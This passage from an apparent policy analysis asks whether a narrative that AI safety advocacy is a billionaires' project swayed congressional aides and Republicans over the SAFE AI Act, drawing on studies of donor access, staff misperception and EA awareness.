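Congressional offices respond to information about donors, but not always with suspicion. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Everyone attending had donated to campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Giving to campaigns is different from funding a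 think tank, and no opponent was attacking the group over the money. Even so, it would be strange if the same offices avoided an advocate merely because rich people funded the advocate's work.

Senior congressional aides also often misjudge opinion in their own districts or states, according to a survey reported in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019). Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. An aide who hears every week that AI safety is a billionaires' project could easily conclude that constituents think so too, even though most constituents have never heard of these donors. The donor story could then affect a vote in Congress even if it hadn't changed any voter's mind.

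Aides are also more likely than voters to recognise the names. Rethink Priorities found that awareness of EA was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income and education. It was two to three times as high among men as among women, and higher among graduates of elite universities than among other people who attended university. Many congressional staff, journalists and technology investors fit that description. But most people who knew of EA liked it, so familiarity could help the advocates as easily as hurt them.

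Fear could matter more than persuasion for Republicans. An aide who thinks a bill is sensible might still advise against it if the Pentagon has called its supporters un-American, yet give a pollster the same answer as before. The federal proposals of late 2026 suggest that this fear has limits, since one Republican still backed the outline of the SAFE AI Act two months after the attacks began. But only one Republican did, and others may have stayed away because of the attacks, because they agreed with Trump about China, or because they disliked the bill.

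Investors and start-up founders matter most to the claim that the donor story produced new opponents, but a national poll of 2,000 adults would include too few of them to measure their views. The best evidence would be interviews that established when each of them first heard about the donors and whether they had already decided to fight the bill.
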